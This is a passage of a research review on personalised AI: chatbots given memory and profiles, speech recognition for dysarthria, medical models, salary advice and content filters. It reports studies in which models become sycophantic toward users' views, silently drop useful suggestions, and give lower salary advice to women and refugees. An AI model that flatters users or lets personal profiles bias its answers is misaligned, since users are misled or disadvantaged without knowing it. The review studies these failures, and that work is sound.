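| Freedom from irrelevant personal references | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
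| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

If ten suggestions would suit a user, a model that knew nothing about her would mention about eight of them, and one with her profile and memories would mention four. Personalisation is meant to narrow the suggestions somewhat, and many people would rather read four ideas than eight. But the missing ideas would have been useful to her, and she cannot know that the chatbot left them out.

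Wang and colleagues describe the falls from "no information" to "both" as average degradations of 41.7%, 45.9% and 61.7%, but these are drops in points on a 100-point scale. They cannot be compared with Meta's 6.97. For sycophancy, a judge rated from 1 to 5 how far each answer had moved towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer. The researchers converted those ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, so each step became 25 points and the average fall was about two and a half steps. Meta counted how many replies failed to challenge a claim that needed it. An answer can lean a long way towards a user's tastes without endorsing anything false, so the PRISK result does not represent an effect nine times as large as Meta's.

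The perfect score for avoiding irrelevant references is also unsurprising, since a model with no information about a user has nothing personal to mention. Annotators' ratings of the answers' usefulness did not consistently rise or fall with the risk scores.

The most persuasive PRISK result comes from a test that reversed a preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured option A now favoured option B. After the reversal, 94.8% of the answers switched sides too. The models seem to have followed the opinion stated in the profile, which is more worrying than a general tendency to be nice.

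OP-Bench had similar results. It has 1,700 test items based on long conversations, and adding a memory system lowered models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. These are relative falls, so they are not comparable with Meta's or PRISK's figures. More than half of the items test for repetition, so the overall score is a poor guide to sycophancy. The separate score for resisting users' factual errors is more useful. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

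### What real conversations do

Unlike these tests of profiles and memory, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used people's real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile that software had extracted from it.

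The models answered ten questions adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, Reddit users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
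|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile usually had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from, but the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversation history did not. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took their side. Even conversations with nothing about the student in them added 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

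Political answers followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations of issues such as immigration and taxes matched their own views, without knowing which explanations drew on their history. Using the history had no significant effect by itself. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations came closer to the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, although few had deliberately shared their politics with it.

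### When a profile makes a chatbot more critical

Knowing more about a user can also lead a chatbot to challenge her more. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on requests for personal advice, with and without a profile listing traits such as age, education and personality. A language model then compared each pair of answers. If the profile made no difference, the personalised answer would rank higher on any given quality about half the time.

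Personalised answers offered more emotional validation in 66% of comparisons and hedged more in 70%, but they were more accepting of the user's framing of her problem in only 27%. Accepting the framing means, for example, suggesting tactics to a user who asks how to stop her boss undermining her, without questioning whether the boss is really doing so.

This is good evidence that a profile does not necessarily make a chatbot flatter its user, but it does not show that the challenges were fair. The researchers had shortened the questions to about a sentence, and the models often used the user's traits to reinterpret the problem. For example, a chatbot told that a woman is anxious may attribute a problem caused by her boss to her anxiety. On questions from the Reddit forum, where the models also received a description of the situation, profiles had no consistent effect on whom the models blamed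 or whether they accepted the user's framing.

Profiles had the opposite effect in debates, where the model had a position to defend and the user was more like a peer. Personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a profile strengthens whatever behaviour the model's role calls for, such as diagnosing as an adviser or trying to get along as a peer.

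They also had two copies of one model argue for ten rounds. Giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. The defender gave up its position more often when the opponent's arguments drew heavily on invented personal experience. The opponent's way of arguing therefore mattered more than the profile, at least for this model.

The two larger studies used different kinds of profiles, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kelley and Riedl assigned traits at random, so a profile usually revealed nothing about the user's opinion on the question. Meta's messages suited the person in the profile, and swapping in somebody else's profile removed nearly all of the effect. A profile seems most likely to shift an answer towards the user's views when it reveals those views.

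### What flattering answers do to people

More agreeable answers matter less if people ignore them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether such answers influence people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves as a poster on the same Reddit forum whom readers had judged to be wrong in a conflict. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

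Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the average difference between people who got approval and people who got disapproval:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
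| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Neither a friendly tone nor an AI label significantly changed the effect on people's judgment. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

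Every group in these experiments received advice, so the results do not show how much approval raised people's confidence and how much disapproval lowered it. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. The study also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, and many intentions to apologise are never carried out.

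In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a result that few experts had predicted. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, some chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some got no advice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had no chatbot, a fairly small effect. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. The more sycophantic chatbot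 brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An ordinary chatbot could leave a user less confident than she would have been alone, but more confident than a critical chatbot would have left her. The studies also cover different topics, and people may weigh arguments about an investment calmly but be much less willing to hear that they treated a friend badly.

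Users seem to like approval only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that approved of them to one that disapproved, and the researchers fear that this preference rewards companies for flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

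Neither study gave the chatbot a stored profile or followed people for months. The worry that chatbots with memory harden people's views therefore combines two separate findings, that profiles often make models more agreeable and that approval can make people surer of themselves. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites research in which repeated exchanges with AI amplified people's biases, which makes a feedback loop like the one in feeds more plausible. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with chatbots, cites a link between a chatbot's endorsement of a delusion and longer conversations. The endorsement may prolong the conversation, or someone deep in a delusion may talk for longer and give the chatbot more to endorse.

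### What users request and what providers add

Some flattery results directly from a user's request. A woman might write in her custom instructions that she wants encouragement when she shares her short stories. If the chatbot then praises a weak story, she has little reason to blame the company. But the chatbot might also tell her she was right to leave her sister out of a family holiday. She didn't have that kind of conversation in mind when she wrote the instruction, and it was the company that decided the instruction would apply there too.

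Most of the sycophancy in these experiments resulted from choices that a provider makes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, software wrote the students' memory profiles, and the researchers, standing in for a provider, added the instruction to personalise. The students did not ask any model to take their side. Providers also decide where to place the profile, and Meta found the largest effect when it came right before the question. They also choose which responses to reward in training.

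A chatbot's warmth setting is a harder case because whether it also brings flattery depends on how the company produces the warmth. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not change people's judgment when the content stayed the same, so a user should be able to have warmth without flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A user who picks "More" on a warmth menu has asked only for a tone, and she cannot see whether the model has also become less accurate or more sycophantic.

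### Attempts to reduce the problem

Wang and colleagues tried having a model first consider whether it needed the user's information to answer the question. They tested this on five models, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are fairly typical:

| Score out of 100 | No user information | Profile and memories | After the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant personal references | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
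| Useful suggestions included | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

The extra step removed most of the needless personal remarks but did much less to reduce missing suggestions and sycophancy. This could make the problem harder to notice, because an answer can still lean towards a user's job or opinions without mentioning them.

Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the memories before the model saw them. This helped only partly, and often made the chatbot worse at using information it should remember. Leaving out the profile would avoid the added sycophancy but also lose the profile's other benefits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out only when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement, but they did not test a way to recognise such questions.

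Jain and colleagues would also let users turn personalisation down and see which remembered details had shaped an answer. This would help people who already suspected a problem, but many might not suspect one, because Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Jain and colleagues suggest that the software could compare its answer with one written without the user's information and offer another point of view if it had become too agreeable. They did not build this, so nobody knows whether users would welcome it.

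## Which groups gain and which lose when a system adapts to its user

Some people gain a lot when a system adapts to them. Speech recognition that gets most of a person's words wrong can get most of them right after training on recordings of their voice. But a medical model that uses age and sex can become more accurate on average but less accurate for older women. A chatbot may also advise a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man applying for the same job.

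### Speech that general software gets wrong

Companies train speech recognition mostly on typical speech, so it often fails people with dysarthria, in which neurological damage makes speech hard to control. Researchers usually measure these failures by word error rate: the number of words the software replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn on the light" and the software writes "turn off the bright light", it has replaced one word and added another, which makes two errors in four words, or 50%. The rate can go above 100% because the software can add any number of words.

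Google's Project Euphonia showed how much adaptation could help people with impaired speech. By August 2021, 1,330 of them had recorded more than a million phrases for the project. *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021) describes how Google made separate models for about 430 people by taking a recogniser trained on typical speech and training it further on each person's recordings. For those with severe impairments, the median error rate on household commands such as "Turn on the TV" fell from around 89% to 13%. The personal models also made fewer errors on average than three speech professionals who transcribed a sample of each person's phrases.

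In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) found a median error rate of 4.6% with personal models and 31% with a general one, across all levels of severity. Recognition improved most for the most severely affected speakers, but they still tended to have more errors than other people. Tomanek and MacDonald found that dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy was particularly hard to model. Results were also poor for some people with mild impairments, who had typically made fewer recordings or had more background noise. The results cover only people who recorded at least 300 phrases, so they leave out anyone who found that too tiring.

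Simple commands need much less speech. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021), the median success rate on home-automation tasks rose from 40% to 81% after 100 people supplied 50 short phrases each. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tomanek, 2022) found that 18 to 20 minutes of speech was enough for 79% of 195 speakers to reach the target accuracy for home automation.

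### From commands to conversation

More recent projects have tried to make personal models good enough for conversation. Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, built one for himself by adapting Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, with 765 recordings of himself reading sentences he had written (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). Fernando Lobo wrote 100 different sentences for the test without seeing Condado's, so the model could not have memorised them.

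Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, also adapted Whisper, working with a German speaker with dysarthria from a brain disease who read aloud for 92 hours, mostly from fairy tales. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) describes a different way to get enough training material. The researchers built a synthetic voice from recordings made before a speaker's illness, made that voice imitate impaired speech, and added the result to real recordings.

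| Study | Speech used for training | Error rate, general model | Error rate, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condado and Lobo | About 3.4 hours, including some for checking | 30.4% | 12.4% |
| Huber and colleagues | 1.4 hours | 128.4% | 15.8% |
| Huber and colleagues | About 99 hours | 128.4% | 9.7% |
| *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* | Real and synthetic speech | 65–76% | 18.3% |

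The studies used different speakers, languages and test sentences, so the table does not show which method is best. But in the two rows for Huber and colleagues, most of the improvement came early. The first 1.4 hours of recordings cut the error rate by about 113 percentage points, and the next 97 hours cut it by only six more.

Those figures are for someone reading aloud. When Huber and colleagues tested the models on speech from everyday use of a phone app, the error rate after 1.4 hours of training was still 38.0%. It took 22.5 hours to bring it down to 16.1%, and all the read-aloud training recordings to reach 7.8%. A person who stopped recording early could therefore get a model that did well when tested on reading aloud but badly in everyday use. Condado and Lobo tested theirs only on recordings from a quiet office, and they say it works noticeably worse in noisy places.

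Both speakers now use their models in daily life. Condado's phone app reads the transcription aloud an average of 1.85 seconds after he finishes speaking, and he uses it for tasks such as ordering coffee. Listeners won't notice some mistakes when the text is read aloud, such as "I want ice cream" transcribed as "I want I scream". The German speaker reported feeling confident enough to speak more often, knowing they could use the app if someone didn't understand.

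These are large benefits, but they took work that people with typical speech do not have to do. The German speaker found recording very hard and needed long breaks. Condado holds a doctorate, can program and had a powerful desktop computer. He and Lobo have published instructions, but they have not yet tested whether someone without their technical skills could follow them.

Methods that need less computing power may also work less well for some people. Condado kept Whisper's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, which a home computer can do. Huber and colleagues found that this method gave their speaker error rates 15% to 39% higher than retraining the whole model. Recordings of impaired speech can reveal a person's health condition, and Huber and colleagues' app sends them to a server, while Condado's sends them only to his own computer.

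Other people could share some of the work. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) examines how deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and their conversation partners should divide the job of adapting captioning software. Listeners can adapt too. Condado's family and close friends already understand him, and he and Lobo hope that other people will learn to understand him by hearing his voice followed by the synthetic one.

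### Teaching a phone to find your own keys

Blind people can get a similar benefit from software that they train to recognise their own belongings. A general object recogniser may identify a wallet, but it can't tell a woman which of three wallets on a table is hers. *VisionAId* (Florea and Spînu, 2026) describes a phone app that can learn this. She films her wallet from about 30 centimetres, then one metre, then two to three metres. The app aims to collect about 50 images and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents the wallet's appearance. When she later looks for the wallet, the app converts the camera's images in the same way. If the numbers are similar enough over several frames, it guides her to the wallet with speech, sound and vibration.

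How similar they have to be depends on the object. A wallet that looks much the same in every image gets a stricter threshold than one whose appearance changes a lot with the angle. The app's headline results cover its speed, distance estimates and banknote recognition, so they do not show how often blind people find their things with it.

A company that added the most common objects to its standard list would still miss many of the items that particular people want to find. For *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) collected 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people who were blind or had low vision. Many filmed remote controls, keys or wallets, but when the researchers grouped similar objects, more than half of the groups contained only one object.

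Training the software is harder for someone who can't see whether the object is in the picture. Massiceti and colleagues asked for videos because a video is more likely to capture the object than a single photo and takes less effort than repeated attempts at a photo. VisionAId automatically discards blurred images. People could also benefit from checking their training images, but *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) notes that very few earlier studies had let them do so.

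Judging by the videos in ORBIT, each person spent about 17 minutes on average filming their objects in isolation. Even so, Massiceti and colleagues saw "massive scope for further innovation", partly because systems trained on tidier image collections did not perform well on videos like these.

### When the average improves and a group loses

Condado's model learned from his own voice, but many medical models adapt to broad facts about a person, such as age, sex or HIV status. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that adding such facts can make predictions worse, though people often assume it can only improve them.

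Here, a group's gain is its error rate under a general model minus its error rate under the personalised one, so a positive number means personalisation helped. By this measure, Condado gained 18 percentage points.

In their simplest example, a model must answer yes or no for each of 101 people. Suppose the question is whether a person has an illness. The general model has no information about age or sex and answers "no" for everyone. The personalised model has both pieces of information.

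| Group | People | Correct answer | Errors, general model | Errors, personalised model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 | −24 |
| Young men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Older women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Older men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 101 | | 50 | 24 | +26 |

Personalisation cuts total errors by more than half, but every young woman goes from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Older men tell the model their age and sex without getting more accurate predictions.

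This happens because the model adds separate adjustments for age and sex. Suppose it answers "yes" when a person's score is above zero. Older men start at −1, being young adds 2, and being a woman adds 2. Young men and older women both score 1, so the model correctly answers "yes" for them. Young women get both additions and score 3, so the model answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

Different numbers would not help. To lift young men and older women above zero, each addition has to be larger than the distance between older men's score and zero. Young women get both additions, so they also end up above zero. The model therefore has to be wrong about at least one of the four groups. Training minimises total errors, so the errors fall on the smallest group, the 24 young women.

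A separate adjustment for young women would solve the problem. If the model subtracted 4 from their score, they would end up at −1. But each added yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups. Three characteristics make 8 groups and ten make 1,024, many of which would contain too few people for a model to learn from.

A group can also lose out when developers choose what information a model will use. Suriyakumar and colleagues give the example of a model that can use only one of two medical tests. Without either test, it would make 20 errors on each of two groups. The first test would cut the first group's errors to 5, while the second would cut the second group's to 10, and neither would help the other group. A developer who wanted the fewest errors overall would choose the first test, and the second group would get no benefit.

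In real data too, personalisation can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups. The researchers trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age and sex reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell by 11.3 percentage points for women under 30, but rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and 2.6 points for women over 60. These groups were small, and the rise among the 49 young men amounts to only one or two more errors. But the researchers also report losses among people whose data they had not used for training.

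They then tested six medical datasets with a common type of model that makes a separate adjustment for each characteristic. On four of them, at least one group would have had significantly fewer errors with the general model or with the predictions meant for another group. More complex models sometimes removed this problem, but sometimes shifted it to another group. On one dataset, adding adjustments for combinations of age and sex helped older men but introduced the problem for older women.

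Using race can also make predictions better for some groups and worse for others. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex lowered the error rate for white men by 8.1 percentage points and raised it for Black men by 2.7 points. Men whose recorded race was "other" would have received more accurate predictions if they had misreported it.

### A right to decline

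A patient who would get a worse prediction after reporting her age should be able to keep it to herself. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, propose systems that let people decide what to report each time they get a prediction. The systems have to satisfy two conditions:

- Reporting a fact must improve the expected accuracy of predictions for the group that reports it.
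- People who report nothing must get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those of a general model trained without this personal information.

In the example with 101 people, young women and older men would choose not to report their age and sex, so they would keep the general model's correct predictions. Young men and older women would report theirs, and their predictions would become correct too. Total errors would fall from 24 to zero.

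To build such a system, developers train a pool of models that use different facts about people. For each combination of facts a person might report, they select the model that predicts best. They then use separate data to check whether each extra question helps, and remove those that don't.

The simplest system that lets people choose what to report about themselves offers only two options, everything or nothing. A more flexible version lets them report any combination of facts. In a third, people answer one question at a time and see how much each answer is likely to help, which can prevent misunderstandings. For example, in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, an HIV-positive patient over 30 might see an expected gain of 3.7 percentage points for reporting her HIV status and 16.7 for reporting both HIV status and age. She could conclude that reporting her age would add 13 points.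 If she instead reports her HIV status first, she sees that reporting her age would then reduce errors by 21.5 points, while an HIV-positive patient under 30 sees that it would make no difference.

Joren and colleagues compared these systems with a standard personalised model on six medical datasets, with these error rates:

| Dataset | Standard personalised model | Report everything or nothing | One question at a time |
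|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% |
| Heart condition, eICU records | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% |
| Heart condition, MIMIC records | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

The right to decline hardly changed the overall error rate, but mainly protected the groups that would have lost. The standard model made predictions significantly worse for at least one group on five of the six datasets, while the everything-or-nothing version did so on none. The large improvements in the last column came mostly from having many models to choose from, so they support better modelling more than user choice. The last version also usually requested less information, between 58% and 92% of what the standard model did.

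The conditions did not always hold for new patients. On the MIMIC heart data, the question-by-question system still performed significantly worse than a general model for one group. A guarantee of average accuracy is also a poor guide to how accurate the system will be for one person, since a woman may be unlike most women of her age.

The researchers assumed that people would share a fact whenever it was likely to improve their prediction. No one in the study had to make that choice, and the researchers recommend studies with real users. Some people might not understand the percentages or might not want an accurate prediction. A patient hoping for an organ transplant could prefer a model that overstates her risk of organ failure.

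Developers can also undo the benefit by filling in what people leave out. If a system guesses the age of a patient who declined to give it, she may get the inaccurate prediction she was trying to avoid, or a worse one if the guess is wrong. On the eICU heart data, wrong guesses could raise a group's error rate by up to 4.6 percentage points. If developers honour refusals, however, they will have less information about the people who refused when they retrain the model or check whether it treats those people well.

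### Chatbots that know who is asking

A chatbot with a memory does not usually tell its user how much each fact about her improves its answers. In the PRISK test, chatbots given a user profile included roughly half the share of useful suggestions that they included without one. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also matters whose profile it is.

The researchers gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, using short scenarios about other people. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, no matter who is asking. The researchers had people review the 42 questions to check that this was true of each one, and dropped nine whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background.

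They then wrote two versions of each of 30 user profiles, one privileged and one disadvantaged. A historian, for example, might hold an endowed chair at an Ivy League university or teach at three community colleges while struggling to pay the rent. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged profiles | Disadvantaged profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
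| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Profiles significantly changed the results of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Six of the larger models did significantly better with advantaged profiles than with disadvantaged ones. The gap ranged from 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. With 33 questions, each question is worth about three points.

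For some models, having any profile mattered much more than whose it was. Llama 3.2 lost 20 points with advantaged profiles and almost 23 with disadvantaged ones, so even a wealthy user would have been better off without a profile. Qwen2.5 7B did 6.9 points better with disadvantaged profiles than with advantaged ones, a bigger gap than any in the other direction. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current chatbots may behave differently.

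Fang and colleagues also tested 81 profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race, and the effects varied by model and by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with female profiles than with male ones when giving advice. Qwen3 4B, in its reasoning mode, did worse with non-binary profiles than with male ones when identifying emotions, but better when giving advice. The researchers conclude that no group was consistently favoured. One standard correction, such as always boosting the answers given to women, therefore could not fix the problem.

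Training small models to ignore irrelevant facts about users had some success. Training Gemma-2-2B on 500 examples changed the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles from 5.5 points in favour of the advantaged to 2.3 points in favour of the disadvantaged. The model's emotional understanding also improved, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions. A model trained to ignore personal facts might also ignore some that its user wanted it to consider.

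### What salary to ask for

Other advice affects people's income more directly. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request at the start of negotiations. The jobs were junior and senior positions in five fields, including law and medicine. Each comparison changed only a short description of the user, such as "female", "Hispanic" or "refugee".

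The researchers asked each question 30 times and compared pairs of users who differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons. Chance alone would have produced about 20 at the conventional 5% threshold. Women often got substantially lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than people who called themselves expatriates.

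The researchers then combined the descriptions that had received the highest and lowest average figures. In 35 of 40 tests, the "male Asian expatriate" was advised to expect significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee". The researchers deliberately picked the extremes, so this is not a typical difference between two users. But it suggests that small biases can add up as a chatbot learns more about someone.

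There is no correct opening request, so these results can't show a gain or loss in accuracy. But the users asked about the same job in the same city, and a woman who followed the advice could be paid less for the same work. A lower request might still be a realistic response to an employer who discriminates.

A company could easily miss this kind of bias. The researchers told models to answer exam questions as people of different backgrounds and, after adjusting for the number of tests, found a significant difference in only two of 720 comparisons. When they had models mark users' answers, every significant difference between men and women came from the models accepting women's answers more often, including wrong ones. Accepting a student's wrong answer doesn't help her, even if it may look like favourable treatment.

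In the salary test, users stated their background in the question. Sorokovikova and colleagues expect the same bias to appear when a chatbot already has this information in its memory, which is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, a chatbot could suggest a lower salary to a woman because of something she mentioned months earlier in an unrelated conversation.

### What decides whether a group gains

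How much a group can gain depends on how badly the general system serves it. Condado gained 32 percentage points by adapting a medium-sized version of Whisper and 18 by adapting the larger and more accurate one. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) suggests that one speaker needed a personal model less because his speech was already clearer. The young women in the example with 101 people had no errors to remove, so personalisation could only hurt them.

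People whom the general system serves badly gain from personalisation only if the system also gets information relevant to the task, and much of the information about a person may not be. In the synthetic voice study, training on fluent speech alone did not help the software understand impaired speech. It needed examples of the impairment. A user's sex and migrant status are even less useful for deciding what a job should pay, but models changed their advice in response to them.

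People are also more likely to benefit if they can tell when adaptation has failed. When Condado's phone reads out the wrong sentence, he hears the mistake and can repeat himself. A woman who asks a chatbot about her salary sees only the figure it gives her, so she can't tell whether it would have given a man a different one.

Providers can check this much more easily. To check a medical model, Suriyakumar and colleagues train just one additional model without the personal information and compare each group's errors under the two. A chatbot company could compare its chatbot's answers to the same questions with different user profiles and with none, as Fang and colleagues did. Both checks require some information about who belongs to which group. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore think that hospitals may need to collect data on race even when a model should not use it, and that hospitals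 should tell patients what the data is for.

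## Effects on people who did not choose the setting

Comparing how well a system serves different groups of users leaves out everyone who doesn't use it. The recruiter whose software learned to show her mostly men might be happy with it, and a survey of its users would not include the women it passed over.

The third-party argument against user control starts from the fact that a setting can be right for the person who chose it and bad for someone else. Better controls would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving the user more precisely what she wants.

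How much a setting matters to people who did not choose it depends on how it affects them. A personal filter for hate speech mostly just fails to help them. A self-driving car that favours its passenger could kill them. A personalised feed affects them if it changes how its reader treats people or votes.

### Hidden from one person only

A personal filter can hide abuse from its target, but everyone else can still read it. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, asked 23 disabled social media users about filters like this. Each person had a 15-minute interview and then joined one of eight focus groups, where the researchers showed mock-ups of possible tools. Some mock-ups used a single switch or slider to hide ableist comments, which demean disabled people. Others had separate controls for different types of comment, such as slurs or accusations of faking a disability.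 A third set replaced the comment with a politer AI-written version or a warning that the user could click through.

Most participants preferred to choose by type, and liked switches better than sliders. One said of comments accusing her of faking, "I would want none at all." Most also liked the warnings, which left the decision to them. Several found the politer versions patronising, and one saw little point in reading a softened insult when everybody else could see the original.

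Some participants therefore wanted the filter to change what everyone saw. One agreed that the filter would protect her more, but disliked that other people could still read and respond to the hateful comment. Others wanted all users to see the warnings, so that people would learn what ableism looks like. Still others wanted a filtered comment to count towards suspending its author. One participant said that "personalized moderation isn't really a solution to unsafe communities".

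The harm can also spread to people who were not insulted themselves, and a filter on the target's phone does not protect them. Heung and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of Americans have held back from posting after seeing harassment online.

Participants also worried about what a filter would hide from its owner. The target of a death threat may need to know about it, so Google's experimental filter, Tune, came with a warning that it was not meant for direct targets of harassment. Others feared that software would hide friends who call themselves "cripples" or quote abuse they have received. Those friends would be third parties too, since they could lose part of their audience because of a filter they had never heard of.

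Some personal controls change what other people see. One participant blocked anyone who quoted his posts to mock him, so that the posts wouldn't reach that person's followers. Creators also blocked people to keep them away from the creators' audiences. But another participant feared that a blocked harasser with a large following would post a screenshot as a trophy and send those followers after the participant.

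Fourteen of the 23 participants were content creators or influencers, and all had disclosed their disability on social media. They probably care more about what others can see than someone with a small private account would.

### A dial for whose life counts

In an old thought experiment, a self-driving car can no longer avoid a crash and must either go straight on and kill a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a dial that would let the passenger decide in advance how the car chooses. In altruistic mode the car puts other people first, in egoistic mode it puts the passenger first, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally.

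Real crashes are rarely so certain, so they also describe a dial with continuous settings. The passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and the pedestrian's life gets the rest, 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person's death and takes the course with the lower result. With *p* as the chance that swerving kills the passenger and *q* as the chance that going straight kills the pedestrian, the car swerves when

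*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*.

In one of their examples, the passenger sets the weight on her own life at 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies each person's chance of death by their weight and chooses the action with the lower score. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, whereas an impartial car, which weights both lives equally, would still swerve.

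Rearranging the formula shows how much risk the car would accept on the passenger's behalf to save a pedestrian who would otherwise certainly die:

| Passenger's weight | Value of her life relative to the pedestrian's | Largest risk the car would accept for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal | Anything short of certain death |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

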